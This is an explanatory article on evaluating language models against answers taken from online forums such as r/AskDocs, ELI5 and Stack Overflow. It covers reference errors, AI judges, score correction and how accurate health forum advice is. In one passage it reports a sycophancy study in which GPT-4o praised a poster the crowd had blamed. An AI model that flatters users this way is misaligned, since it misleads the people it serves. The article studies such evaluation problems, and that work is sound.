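# Evaluating AI Answers Against Flawed Human Answers from Online Communities

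## How forum answers become reference answers

Researchers who test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often take questions and replies from online communities where members of the public answer each other's questions. Examples include Stack Overflow, which serves programmers, and Reddit, a discussion site whose topical forums, called subreddits, include r/AskDocs for medical questions. The researchers use the replies either as reference answers a model must match or as human answers it must beat. Some of the replies are wrong, incomplete or out of date, and others give one opinion on a matter where people differ.

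Researchers use forum data partly because real people wrote the questions in their own words, and partly because forum members wrote the answers for free. Expert judgments are expensive. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists to choose the better of two answers to a question. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes and cost $3.25. At that rate, getting one expert opinion on every question in ELI5, a dataset of about 272,000 Reddit questions, would cost about $884,000. Some researchers still avoid forum replies. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, a 2026 paper on the kind of health question people ask on Reddit, took its questions and answers from official health sources because forum posts lack clinically validated answers.

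### Basic terms

A community answer is any answer posted on a public forum or question site, whether by a layperson or a professional. It becomes a reference answer when an evaluation scores a model's answer against it or compares the two.

A model's true accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, judged against the facts. Its measured score is the share of questions on which its answer agrees with the reference answer. Evaluations usually report the measured score as a proxy for true accuracy. How good a proxy it is depends partly on the reference error rate, the share of questions whose reference answer is wrong.

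One Reddit reply shows how a model's measured score can differ from its true accuracy. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, includes the reply in a random sample of its training data. A user had asked about several terms from discrete mathematics, and the reply defined a relation as antisymmetric if swapping two different things always changes whether the relation holds. The textbook definition is weaker and requires only that the relation never hold in both directions between two different things. Divisibility among positive whole numbers is antisymmetric, but it fails the reply's definition because 2 does not divide 3 and 3 does not divide 2, so swapping them changes nothing. A model that gave the textbook definition would be correct but would disagree with the reference, so its true accuracy would go up without raising its measured score.

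Many evaluations now use an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, to decide whether two differently worded answers agree. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates how recent a model's training data are, the AI judge gives each answer separate ratings for factual accuracy and faithfulness to the reference. Only the faithfulness rating counts as the main score. The benchmark does not use forum answers, but the same distinction applies to evaluations that do.

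To find out whether references or judges can be trusted, researchers need an audited subset, a sample of questions on which trusted experts have established the correct verdict. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots correct the false assumptions in patients' questions. Two physicians on the research team labelled 165 items that an AI judge had also labelled, and the judge agreed with them 93 percent of the time. This audit supports the judge but does not show whether the Reddit physicians whose replies are in the dataset gave good advice.

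### Three roles for a forum answer

In the first role, the forum answer is an answer key. In ELI5, a model writes an explanation, and the evaluation measures how closely it resembles the reply that Reddit users voted highest. MedRedQA, a collection of 51,000 patient questions from r/AskDocs with physicians' replies, serves the same purpose in medicine. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) still uses 1,000 of those questions to test current systems.

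A forum answer can also be the answer a model is compared against. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, showed health professionals a question from r/AskDocs with two unlabelled replies, one by a physician on the forum and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was better. In this design, the model's reply only has to be judged better than the physician's, not similar to it. A bad forum answer therefore makes the model look better than it is, which is the opposite of what a bad answer key does.

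Finally, forum answers can serve as a crowd verdict. On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the replies to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when this is unwarranted. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. The Reddit reply blamed the poster, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", which was scored as a failure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still relies on 2,000 posts in which the crowd blamed the poster.

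Whether a forum answer is a reference answer depends on how an evaluation uses it, not on its text. Cheng and colleagues treat the crowd's verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole as ground truth. They also compare models with human replies to open-ended requests for advice, but state that they do not regard those replies as the true answers.

### How sites and researchers pick an answer

A popular question may attract dozens of replies, but an evaluation normally keeps only one, most often chosen by votes. On Reddit, the top-voted answer is the one with the highest score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes. In *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving*, a study of the subreddit r/medical_advice, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe votes as signs of agreement, relevance or perceived quality. These are different qualities, and an answer can have any of them without being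 correct.

Researchers differ on how well upvotes measure an answer's quality. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025) takes the highest upvotes on r/AskDocs to reflect "a consensus on the relevance and quality of the answers", whereas Xu and colleagues call upvotes "a noisy proxy" for quality. The more cautious view fits the data better, at least for quiet forums. The average post on r/medical_advice drew 3.3 comments, so the top reply may have had only two or three competitors. Rankings can also change over time. On r/AmItheAsshole a bot sets the official verdict after 18 hours, but *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) warns that comment scores can change drastically after that, so a researcher who downloads the thread a year later may find a different top comment.

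Stack Overflow and similar sites add a second signal by letting the person who asked mark one reply as the accepted answer. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means only that the answer "worked for them personally". Some askers never come back to accept anything, and those who do may leave the mark in place when a better answer arrives. Microsoft gives users of its own question site much the same warning. Acceptance can also influence votes. Meta Stack Exchange explains that most sites in the Stack Exchange network pin the accepted answer to the top of the page, though Stack Overflow does not. Where the answer is pinned, readers see it first, which probably brings it extra votes, so acceptance and a high vote count are not necessarily independent evidence of quality.

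Medical forums often check credentials as well. Anyone can reply on r/AskDocs, but moderators verify the qualifications of health professionals and display them in a label beside each reply. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* states that only verified professionals answer there, but Ayers and colleagues describe the forum as open to all. The MedRedQA dataset, however, excludes replies from people who aren't verified professionals. To verify their credentials on r/medical_advice, members upload a photograph of an employment badge next to a handwritten username. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528,383 comments from that forum and found that 55,296 came from people with a medical label. Physicians wrote about a fifth of those.

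A writer who passes a check of this kind may still be answering outside their specialty, in a hurry, about a patient they cannot examine. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, took the most upvoted physician-labelled reply to each of 50 questions on r/AskDocs. They could not confirm the credentials themselves and did not know anyone's specialty, so they presented the replies as examples of what the public can read online, "rather than as benchmarks of physician performance". Sambara and colleagues describe the reference answers in such datasets as "often imperfect", which they attribute to clinicians' limited time.

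### From a Reddit thread to a stored reference: ELI5

The name ELI5 comes from the subreddit r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for explanations simple enough for a small child. Fan and colleagues began with its threads up to July 2018. They kept a question if it and at least one of its replies each had a score of two or more, to make sure that at least one person besides the author had read the thread and approved of it. About 272,000 questions passed.

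The evaluation used the top-voted answer to each question as the reference. In 63 percent of the threads, at least one other reply had also cleared the threshold, but the evaluation didn't use it. A model that gave the same explanation as the runner-up would be scored against the top-voted answer, even if its explanation was sound.

They then searched an archive of web pages, excluding Reddit, for the 100 pages most relevant to each question. They cut these down to a support document, about 860 words long on average, that a model could use to write its answer. Finally, they divided the questions into 237,000 for training, 10,000 for tuning and 25,000 for testing, choosing the tuning and testing questions so that none closely resembled a training question.

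The 2019 study scored models with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a model's answer shares with the reference. A false answer that reuses the reference's vocabulary can therefore score higher than a correct one in different words. The study's best model scored 28.9 out of 100 on single-word overlap, compared with 16.7 for simply returning the stored answer to the most similar training question.

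Nobody checked whether the replies were true before they became references. Fan and colleagues later read 500 randomly chosen question-answer pairs and judged that 94.5 percent of the answers fully addressed the question. They had the support documents to consult, but only 65 percent of those documents contained a complete answer, so for many pairs the documents could not have confirmed everything in the reply. Most of the failures they print are evasive answers. One person asked what it means when their vision briefly turns white, and the stored reference included the sentence "Time to see a doctor." Another asked what a trip through Jupiter would be like and was told to read a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. These evasions are easy to spot, but the faulty definition of antisymmetry is fluent, and a reader without some mathematics would accept it.

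### Four kinds of flaw

A reference answer can let an evaluation down in several ways:

- It can be factually wrong, like the definition of antisymmetry.
- It can be incomplete. A Reddit reply on why people go bald on top offered one theory, about tension in the scalp, and an expert whom Xu and colleagues consulted objected that it left out the other causes.
- It can be outdated. A commenter on Stack Overflow pointed out that an accepted answer about Rails, a toolkit for building websites, was "obsolete" from version 3.0.0 onwards.
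- The question may have no single right answer. One person asked r/explainlikeimfive which games console was best, and the stored reply recommended the Wii if the child was seven.

Even a recent answer can be outdated. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, the source of the Rails example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated" and found 52,177 answers with such a comment. In 58.4 percent of cases the comment came within a day of the answer, which suggests that the answer was already obsolete when it was posted. Only about a fifth of the obsolete answers were later updated, by their authors or by other users. These figures are approximate, since a manual check showed that a quarter of the answers found were not obsolete. Zhang and colleagues also separate answers that no longer work from those that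 still work on older software. The Rails answer is of the second kind, so whether it is an error depends on which version the asker runs. If an evaluation leaves the version out of the question, there is no way to tell whether the answer is wrong.

A reference error rate fits some of these flaws better than others. An expert can look up the meaning of "antisymmetric" and count the reply as an error. Whether the baldness reply counts as an error depends on how complete the reviewer thinks an answer must be. The games console reply can't be checked against any fact, so a measured score shows only how often the model agrees with the top-voted reply.

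### Independent and correlated errors

The effect of a wrong reference also depends on whether the model makes the same mistake. Errors are independent when the mistakes in the reference don't help predict the model's mistakes. For example, a physician's typo in a dose doesn't make a model more likely to give the same wrong number. A model that gives the right dose then loses a point because its answer doesn't match the reference.

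Errors are correlated when the model and the reference share them more often than they would by chance. If the faulty definition of antisymmetry appears in many threads and a model has learned it, the model repeats it, the judge marks it as matching the reference, and the model gets a point for a false answer. Independent errors mostly push the measured score below true accuracy, but shared errors raise the score, and enough of them can make a poor model look good.

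Language models probably share some mistakes with forum answers, because they learn by predicting text, much of it from the public web, including forum threads. Xu and colleagues thought the version of GPT-3 they tested, a 2022 model from OpenAI, might have been trained on the whole ELI5 dataset. As a precaution, they collected fresh questions from the second half of 2021, after the model's training data ended in June. They did not measure how many mistakes the model had picked up. Fresh questions stop a model from reciting a particular stored reply, but a misconception that Reddit users repeated for ten years will still turn up in both the new replies and the model's answers. A model could also learn the same mistake without being trained on the forum, if its training data included the misleading article that the forum's members had read.

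Text can also move from models to forums, when a forum member pastes in a chatbot's answer and a researcher later collects it as a human reference. MedRedQA is fairly safe from this because its threads end in April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. The replies that Cornelisse and colleagues collected in June 2025 are protected only by the forum's moderators, who remove AI-generated content when they recognise it. In either direction, a mistake shared by the model and the reference is scored as a correct answer. Finding such mistakes requires a subset in which someone has checked the reference as well as the model's answer.

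## Three views on using forum answers as references

Most researchers who build tests from forum data know that some of the answers are wrong. Some use the answers unchanged, while others replace them with expert answers, written marking criteria or fact checks. A third group keeps the forum answers, estimates how often they mislead, and adjusts the scores. Some researchers combine two of these policies. Few papers argue for their policy at length, and the reasons usually appear in a paragraph on how the authors built their dataset.

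### Using forum answers as they are

The main attraction of forum data is the questions. A medical exam presents a coherent case with the relevant facts included, whereas real patients mention important details late and build mistaken beliefs into their questions (Munnangi and Savage, 2026, *ThReadMed-QA*). Sambara and colleagues give an example modelled on posts from r/AskDocs. A person whose smart ring has recorded a resting heart rate of 20 beats a minute asks whether to call their doctor about a chest examination. The physician replies that the reading is probably wrong, because anyone with that heart rate would be unresponsive. An examiner would be unlikely to invent this question. Sambara and colleagues add that HealthBench, a medical test in which graders apply written criteria, relies on synthetic patient questions and so misses failures on questions like this.

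Munnangi and Savage collected 2,437 conversations from r/AskDocs in which a patient asked at least two follow-up questions and a verified professional answered every one. They ran five models on 238 of the conversations, and an AI judge scored each reply against the physician's. GPT-5 earned full marks on 41.2 percent of the 948 questions. Munnangi and Savage say the dataset has an "ecological validity that synthetic and adversarial benchmarks cannot replicate", meaning that it resembles the situations in which patients actually seek advice.

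Munnangi and Savage give a reply full marks only if it matches the forum physician's explanation, next steps and level of urgency, and includes any warning the physician gave. If the physician was too relaxed about a symptom, a model could score zero for correctly advising the patient to go to hospital. They concede that forum replies "may themselves vary in completeness" and recommend checking the judge's scores against physicians' ratings.

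In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) paired 1,318 Stack Overflow questions about Java projects with their accepted answers. They did not check whether the answers were correct, and they defend acceptance as a "practical proxy for correctness" that other researchers also use. They preferred the original text to questions and answers that a language model had rebuilt from developers' discussions, because a model that has seen the solution may leave hints of it in the question.

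The policy also has some theory behind it. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied how to find the better of two models on a task with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Let *q* be the share of reference answers that are correct, and let the better model's true accuracy exceed the other's by ε. If the references' errors are independent of the models' errors, the expected gap between the measured scores is

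(2*q* − 1) × ε.

If 20 percent of the references are wrong, a true gap of 5 points between two models shrinks to 3, but the better model still scores higher on a large enough test. The gap disappears only when half the references are wrong.

Dorner and Hardt also proved that, with a large enough fixed budget for labels, buying one label for each of many questions beats buying several labels for each of fewer questions and taking a majority vote. A vote among three labellers widens the expected gap by a factor of at most 1.5, while tripling the number of questions reduces random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. By this reasoning, a researcher who only wants to know which model is better should collect more threads before collecting second opinions on existing ones.

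Evidence from image recognition supports the same conclusion. Hardt writes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures do not. Researchers retrained the main models from the heyday of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on a deliberately different collection of noisy web data, and the models ranked in the same order. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that removing mislabelled images from ImageNet did not change the ranking of 34 models by one standard measure.

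### Replacing them

Critics of forum references object that nobody wrote the answers to serve as a standard. A physician on r/AskDocs is helping one person, unpaid, and may write only two sentences. As models improve, such replies will more often be worse than the AI answers evaluated against them.

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gave an early and much-cited sign of this. Crowd workers rated outputs from four language models alongside the reference texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and wikiHow guides rather than forum answers. One group gave only an overall score from 1 to 5, and another also looked for specific errors. The paper reports that the references had the lowest overall rating of the five, but this is true only for the workers who also looked for errors, and only by 0.01 points (3.50, against 3.51 for the next lowest).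 The other group placed the references third, at 3.62.

The same workers marked factual errors in 8.3 percent of the references, more than for any of the four models. However, crowd workers were poor at finding such errors. In a second experiment, they marked 4.3 percent of ordinary model outputs as factually wrong, while the researchers' careful check of a sample found errors in 20.3 percent. The gap was larger when the model had been told to sound authoritative. The study therefore shows that readers in 2023 did not clearly prefer the human references, but it is weak evidence that the references were less accurate. The stored references are unchanged since then, although models have improved greatly.

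More recent papers base the case on standards of evidence. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance, and offer a checklist for reporting them. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* is similarly cautious about answer keys. Its main dataset contains 16,412 questions and answers from fourteen online resources of the US National Institutes of Health. The paper argues that these questions are similar enough to Reddit questions to stand in for them.

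An evaluation can replace the forum answer without giving the model another text to match. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged chatbots' answers directly, using a board-certified specialist's likely answer as the standard. In *HealMed* (2026), graders consult an expert-verified answer but use it only as guidance. A reply can earn the top mark for completeness without including every detail of that answer, as long as it leaves out nothing essential.

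Written criteria can replace a reference answer altogether, but their value depends on who writes them. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They chose correctly 92 percent of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61 percent with criteria written by Google's Gemini. Guessing would have given about 50 percent.

Fact checking tests individual statements instead of comparing a reply with a whole reference answer. *MedScore* (2025) splits a medical reply into separate claims and verifies each one. It still draws on a forum, using 300 questions from r/AskDocs and physicians' replies that a language model rewrote in plainer language without adding diagnoses or treatments. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), which tests knowledge of software development, keeps only questions with short, unambiguous answers and attaches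 evidence for each. This makes grading more reliable, but it excludes open-ended questions that developers often ask, such as how to write code that follows a set of design principles.

### Keeping them and correcting for their errors

Researchers who favour correction point out that experts and AI judges make mistakes too. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem in screening tests. If they know how often a test misses a disease and how often it gives a false alarm, they can estimate how many people are ill.

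Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same idea to AI judges. People grade a sample of the answers the judge has graded to estimate its sensitivity and specificity, and a formula from 1978 uses these to correct the score on the full test. The correction can be large. Suppose a judge fails 10 percent of correct answers and passes 30 percent of incorrect ones. A model with a true accuracy of 50 percent would then score 60, and one with 90 percent would score 84, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

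The framework Lee and colleagues used also fits community answers, though they were not writing about forums. Agreement with the reference replaces the screening test, and auditing a subset of the AI answers shows how often correct answers disagree with the reference and how often incorrect ones agree.

When nobody knows how much the model's errors overlap with the reference's, researchers can report a range instead of a single number. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), a simulation study of diagnostic models, calculates a best case, where the model and the imperfect reference agree as much as possible, and a worst case, where they agree as little as possible. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time on a yes-or-no task, the measured score could be anywhere from 80 to 100 percent, although the model's true accuracy is 90 percent.

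### How each side answers the others

The dispute arises partly because people use scores for different purposes. A company choosing between two models may need only their ranking, and defenders of uncorrected forum answers can point out that applying the same correction to every model rescales all the scores without changing their order. A regulator deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough to advise patients needs to know its true accuracy, which an uncorrected score can misstate. For example, all five models in Munnangi and Savage's test fell short of full marks on the same 449 of 948 questions. Munnangi and Savage attribute this to a gap between current models and physicians, but the physician's reply to some of those questions may instead have been incomplete or unusual. We can't tell from the scores which explanation applies.

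Even the ranking can be wrong if the references' errors favour the weaker model. Suppose model A alone is right on 12 percent of questions and model B alone is right on 8 percent, so A is better by 4 points. If the references are correct for 75 percent of the questions only A gets right and 95 percent of the questions only B gets right, Dorner and Hardt's more general formula puts B ahead by 1.2 points. They consider such cases unusual.

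Critics reply that public answers make such cases more likely, because models can train on them. Alebachew and colleagues tested two models from 2024 and found that high scores often came from repeating Stack Overflow answers word for word. The models also did worse on questions posted after their training data ended. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that builders of new benchmarks copy old labels, including the errors. It also found that one leading reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers, usually during training, agreed with the wrong label on 78 percent of the mislabelled items the audit detected, compared with 38 percent for similar models. The paper suggests that this model had seen the test data or had been tuned too closely to the benchmark.

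The image-recognition evidence has a similar weakness. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that 6 percent of ImageNet's test images were mislabelled. On the mislabelled images that reviewers could relabel, the ranking of models changed drastically once the labels were corrected. Hardt himself warns that the earlier stability of model rankings does not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones.

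Those who keep forum answers as references have a good argument against treating commissioned experts as a gold standard. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers by hand and more than 1,800 others with the help of a language model, and found that authors frequently leave out details needed to judge whether their human evaluations are reliable. Paying people does not by itself produce better verdicts. Wei and colleagues propose fuller reporting, which would let readers see which expert answers deserve trust but would not reduce the cost of hiring experts.

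Supporters of correction say it costs less, because experts need to check only a sample. For a judge as unreliable as the one described above, Lee and colleagues' method would typically need several hundred checked answers to place a model's true accuracy within a range ten points wide. At the price Xu and colleagues paid per question, those checks would cost less than $3,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of expert opinions on all of ELI5.

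Supporters of replacement can respond that, once experts have checked a sample, it would be simpler to score the model on that sample and ignore the rest. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay partly supports this objection. When a new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of trusted answers would. If forum members are treated as the judge, new models may already be at least as good on many questions. Correction also needs correct verdicts. Lee and colleagues treat human grades as the truth and assume that any disagreement among graders has been settled. No formula can recover the true accuracy of an answer to a question of opinion, such as which games console is best.

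### Where they part

Five questions of fact lie behind these disagreements:

1. How often are forum answers wrong? Using them as they are is much easier to defend if the reference error rate is 3 percent than if it is 30 percent.
2. Do the errors cancel between models, or do some models gain because they share the references' mistakes?
3. What does it show when a model beats a human reply that a volunteer wrote quickly and for another purpose?
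4. Do safety findings survive when the physician or the crowd that set the standard may have been mistaken?
5. Can statistical correction recover true accuracy without any trusted answers, and if not, how many does it need?

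## How accurate health forum answers are

Researchers were checking health advice on public forums long before anyone used it to test language models. Most wanted to know whether forums endanger patients, so few measured the share of questions with a wrong answer, which a reference error rate requires. Their figures for wrong or misleading advice range from about 6 percent to more than half. Forums differ in quality, but much of this range comes from differences in the studies' counting methods.

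### Whole threads

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016), in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, chose 25 threads about diabetes, HIV and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. They looked for questions that the poster could, and probably should, have taken to a doctor. Eight doctors and nine people without medical training rated threads from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on five criteria: accuracy, completeness, how sensible the replies were, whether a reader would act appropriately, and how useful the poster would find them. Adding the five ratings gives a total score between 5 and 25.

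The assessors returned 79 assessments, 78 of them complete. Of the complete assessments, 25 scored in the best band (5 to 10), 38 in the next, 12 in the third and 3 in the worst (21 to 25). In 11 of the 79 assessments (14 percent), the assessor called the information somewhat or very inaccurate. In 18 (23 percent), the assessor said it covered very little or none of what they would expect to see. Assessors predicted in only three assessments that a reader might act in a way that endangered someone's health.

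These percentages are shares of assessments rather than threads, and several people assessed each thread. In the individual ratings, 6 of the 25 threads (24 percent) were marked inaccurate by at least one assessor, but only 1 (4 percent) was marked inaccurate by more than half of its assessors.

In the thread that a majority marked down, a parent on Reddit posted a photograph of a child's spots and asked whether they were chickenpox. Four doctors scored the thread 13, 18, 18 and 23, and three lay assessors scored it 10, 12 and 15. Two of the doctors gave it the worst possible mark for accuracy, while a third gave it the middle one. They all read the same mixture of good and bad replies, some of which told the parent to see a doctor. The parent later reported having gone.

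The assessors were similarly divided over a Mumsnet thread in which a mother asked whether to expose her five-month-old baby to chickenpox to get the disease out of the way. One doctor scored the thread 23, and the other five assessors scored it between 10 and 18. Several replies advised against the idea, and the mother concluded that the best age to catch chickenpox was between two and six. Someone who reads the whole thread sees the corrections as well as the mistakes, but an evaluation that keeps only one reply as its reference may keep a mistake without its correction. Ratings of whole threads are therefore weak evidence of how often such a reference is wrong.

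### Single pieces of advice

*Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) checked individual replies on two parenting sites, BabyCenter and What to Expect. Farrell, a health sciences librarian, collected six months of questions and answers and compared the advice with four reference works that summarise medical evidence for clinicians. These works fully or partly supported 54.1 percent of the advice on BabyCenter and 47.2 percent on What to Expect.

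Most of the remaining advice was not shown to be wrong. The reference works contradicted 16.2 percent of all advice on BabyCenter (12 of 74 pieces) and 6.3 percent on What to Expect. Farrell found no evidence either way for another 23 percent on BabyCenter and 25 percent on What to Expect, often because the advice concerned a natural remedy that nobody had studied well. The paper does not account for the other 7 percent or so on BabyCenter and 22 percent on What to Expect, but this is probably advice on prevention, such as vaccination, which Farrell excluded from the comparison.

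The error rate depends heavily on how advice that nobody could check is counted. On BabyCenter, it is 16 percent if unsupported advice counts as acceptable, 23 percent if everything the reference works did not settle is left out, and 39 percent if unsupported advice counts as wrong. The corresponding rates for What to Expect are 6, 12 and 31 percent.

Some researchers do count unsupported advice as wrong. In *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group*, Høj, Thomsen and colleagues (2025) classified 7,515 comments from a group about asthma, allergies and eczema. They called a comment misleading if it contained even one wrong or unproven detail. By that standard, 12 percent were misleading, 11 percent were useful and 77 percent were neither, since many members were only offering support or sharing experiences. But among the 1,698 comments that encouraged a change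 of behaviour, 52 percent were misleading. This higher figure is more relevant to researchers looking for reference answers, because they would discard expressions of sympathy, but it includes advice that may turn out to be right.

How misinformation is defined matters just as much in mental health. For *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction* (Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn, 2023), two psychologists coded 1,534 posts and comments from two Italian Facebook groups. They found misinformation in 26.1 percent of these statements but in 78.5 percent of the threads, because one misleading statement was enough for a thread to count. More than half of the misleading statements went beyond what the writer could know. For example, a member might tell another that their symptoms could be an anxiety disorder, which may well be true. Statements with false content made up only 7.7 percent of the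 total. But 57 percent of the replies offering factual knowledge contained some kind of misinformation, compared with 9 percent of those offering emotional support.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of advice. Knoepke, Slack and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board*, studied advice exchanged among people with implanted defibrillators, devices that can shock a dangerous heart rhythm back to normal. Knoepke and a heart-rhythm specialist judged 82 pieces of advice. They considered 50 percent generally appropriate, 24 percent inappropriate for most patients and 6 percent controversial. The other 20 percent, such as advice about a device setting that suits only some patients, lacked the context needed to support it.

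General advice on this board was usually better than specific advice. One member sensibly told another to inform the surgeon and anaesthetist about the device before an unrelated operation. Another assured someone who had already had an infection that a second was even less likely than the usual 1 percent, and the reviewers judged this advice inappropriate. Members tended to understate the risks of surgery on the device and overstate those of everyday electrical equipment. Knoepke and colleagues add that heart patients mostly bring highly specific questions to such boards. If other forums are similar, a dataset of real patients' questions will contain a lot of the less reliable advice.

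### Replies that are accurate but do not answer the question

A true statement can still be a poor reference answer. *Answers to Health Questions* (Kanthawala, Vermeesch and colleagues, 2016) examined 60 questions from the diabetes community on WebMD, an American health site. A third were requests for facts, a third for advice on what to do, and a third for other people's experiences or opinions. A family nurse practitioner judged all 219 replies and up to three Google results for each question.

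| Question asked for | Replies that answered it | Search results that answered it | Clinically valid replies | Clinically valid search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 53% | 33% | 56% | 65% |
| What to do | 61% | 13% | 63% | 40% |
| Experiences or opinions | 61% | 38% | 45% | 48% |

Forum replies answered the question about twice as often as search results did. Overall, the two were about equally valid, at 53 percent for forum replies and 51 percent for search results. The other 47 percent of forum replies were not necessarily false, because the nurse practitioner who judged validity also considered safety, the reader's likely health literacy and whether a page was advertising something.

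One person with a blood sugar reading of 490, which is dangerously high, asked how to bring it down and get rid of blurred vision. A member told them to wash their hands, test again, and call an ambulance or go to an emergency room if the reading was still as high. The nurse practitioner marked this reply as valid but not relevant because it did not explain how to get rid of the blurred vision, though it was arguably the advice the person most needed. A second clinician checked 15 of the questions, and the two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

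### Who does the judging

Laypeople tend to rate health answers higher than professionals do. In *Quality of health answers in social Q&A* (2012), 40 nurses, 40 librarians and 40 users of Yahoo! Answers, a general question site, rated a total of 400 health answers from the site on ten criteria, including accuracy, completeness and politeness. The nurses and librarians gave lower ratings than the users on most criteria. The nurses' and librarians' ratings did not differ significantly, which offers some support for Farrell's reliance on a librarian's judgement. However, two groups can give similar average ratings while disagreeing about which answers are wrong.

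The gap between doctors and lay assessors is less consistent in the assessments Cole and colleagues collected. On the Reddit chickenpox thread, the doctors' average score was 18 and the lay assessors' was about 12. Across all the threads, though, both groups marked the information as inaccurate in 14 percent of their assessments (8 of 58 for doctors and 3 of 21 for lay assessors). The comparison is rough because only doctors assessed the HIV threads. Cole and colleagues noticed that the two groups mostly agreed about accuracy and completeness but differed about whether a reader would act unwisely.

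Tests with chatbot answers suggest that laypeople notice some errors but miss others. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, patients found potentially harmful answers as useful as the rest, but physicians rated them lower. In *But it sounded confident*, the share of participants who rejected inaccurate advice varied widely, reaching 76.5 percent for one item. Most people who vote on forum answers are also laypeople, so they may approve of replies that a professional would reject.

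Experts also disagree, even within a specialty. Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 300 posts from two subreddits where people share photographs of skin problems. For each post, they took the most upvoted comment that offered a diagnosis. Three dermatologists then diagnosed the problem themselves and rated the comment. In 31 percent of cases, the comment named a condition none of the three had suggested. The comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy (5 is best).

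All three dermatologists gave the same diagnosis for only 52.3 percent of the posts, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. They worked from patients' own photographs and brief descriptions, and recommended seeing a dermatologist in 89 percent of their reviews. The 31 percent could therefore be too high or too low. The dermatologists could see the comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have influenced them to agree with it and made the comments look more accurate. But some of the comments they rejected may have been right. Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only about 75 percent of remote diagnoses agreed with those made in a clinic. An audited subset built from photographs like these would contain a fair number of wrong verdicts.

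### Differences between conditions

*Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 articles and found more evidence of poor information than of good. Most of the advice about heart failure and sickle cell disease was low-quality or inaccurate. There was little misinformation about endometriosis, glaucoma or microtia, a malformation of the ear. Findings on the quality of diabetes information differed between articles.

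Individual figures vary in the same way:

- *Endometriosis Communities on Reddit* cites a study of Facebook pages in which 94 percent of educational posts were accurate.
- Farrell cites a diabetes forum for retired people where 74 percent of the advice agreed completely with guidelines and 9 percent was inaccurate or potentially misleading.
- *Quality of Weight Loss Advice on Internet Forums* found that 56 of 654 pieces of advice, or 8.6 percent, contradicted clinical guidelines.
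- *Social Media Content of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Groups and Pages on Facebook* found potentially harmful information about this lung disease in 5 percent of 523 posts.

Each study defined a bad answer differently, so it is hard to say how much of this variation comes from the conditions themselves. Treadgold and colleagues found no tool designed to appraise the quality of support forums. Researchers sometimes borrow tools made for health leaflets and websites. The criteria in these tools include naming sources and describing the risks of treatment, but a forum reply can be correct without doing either.

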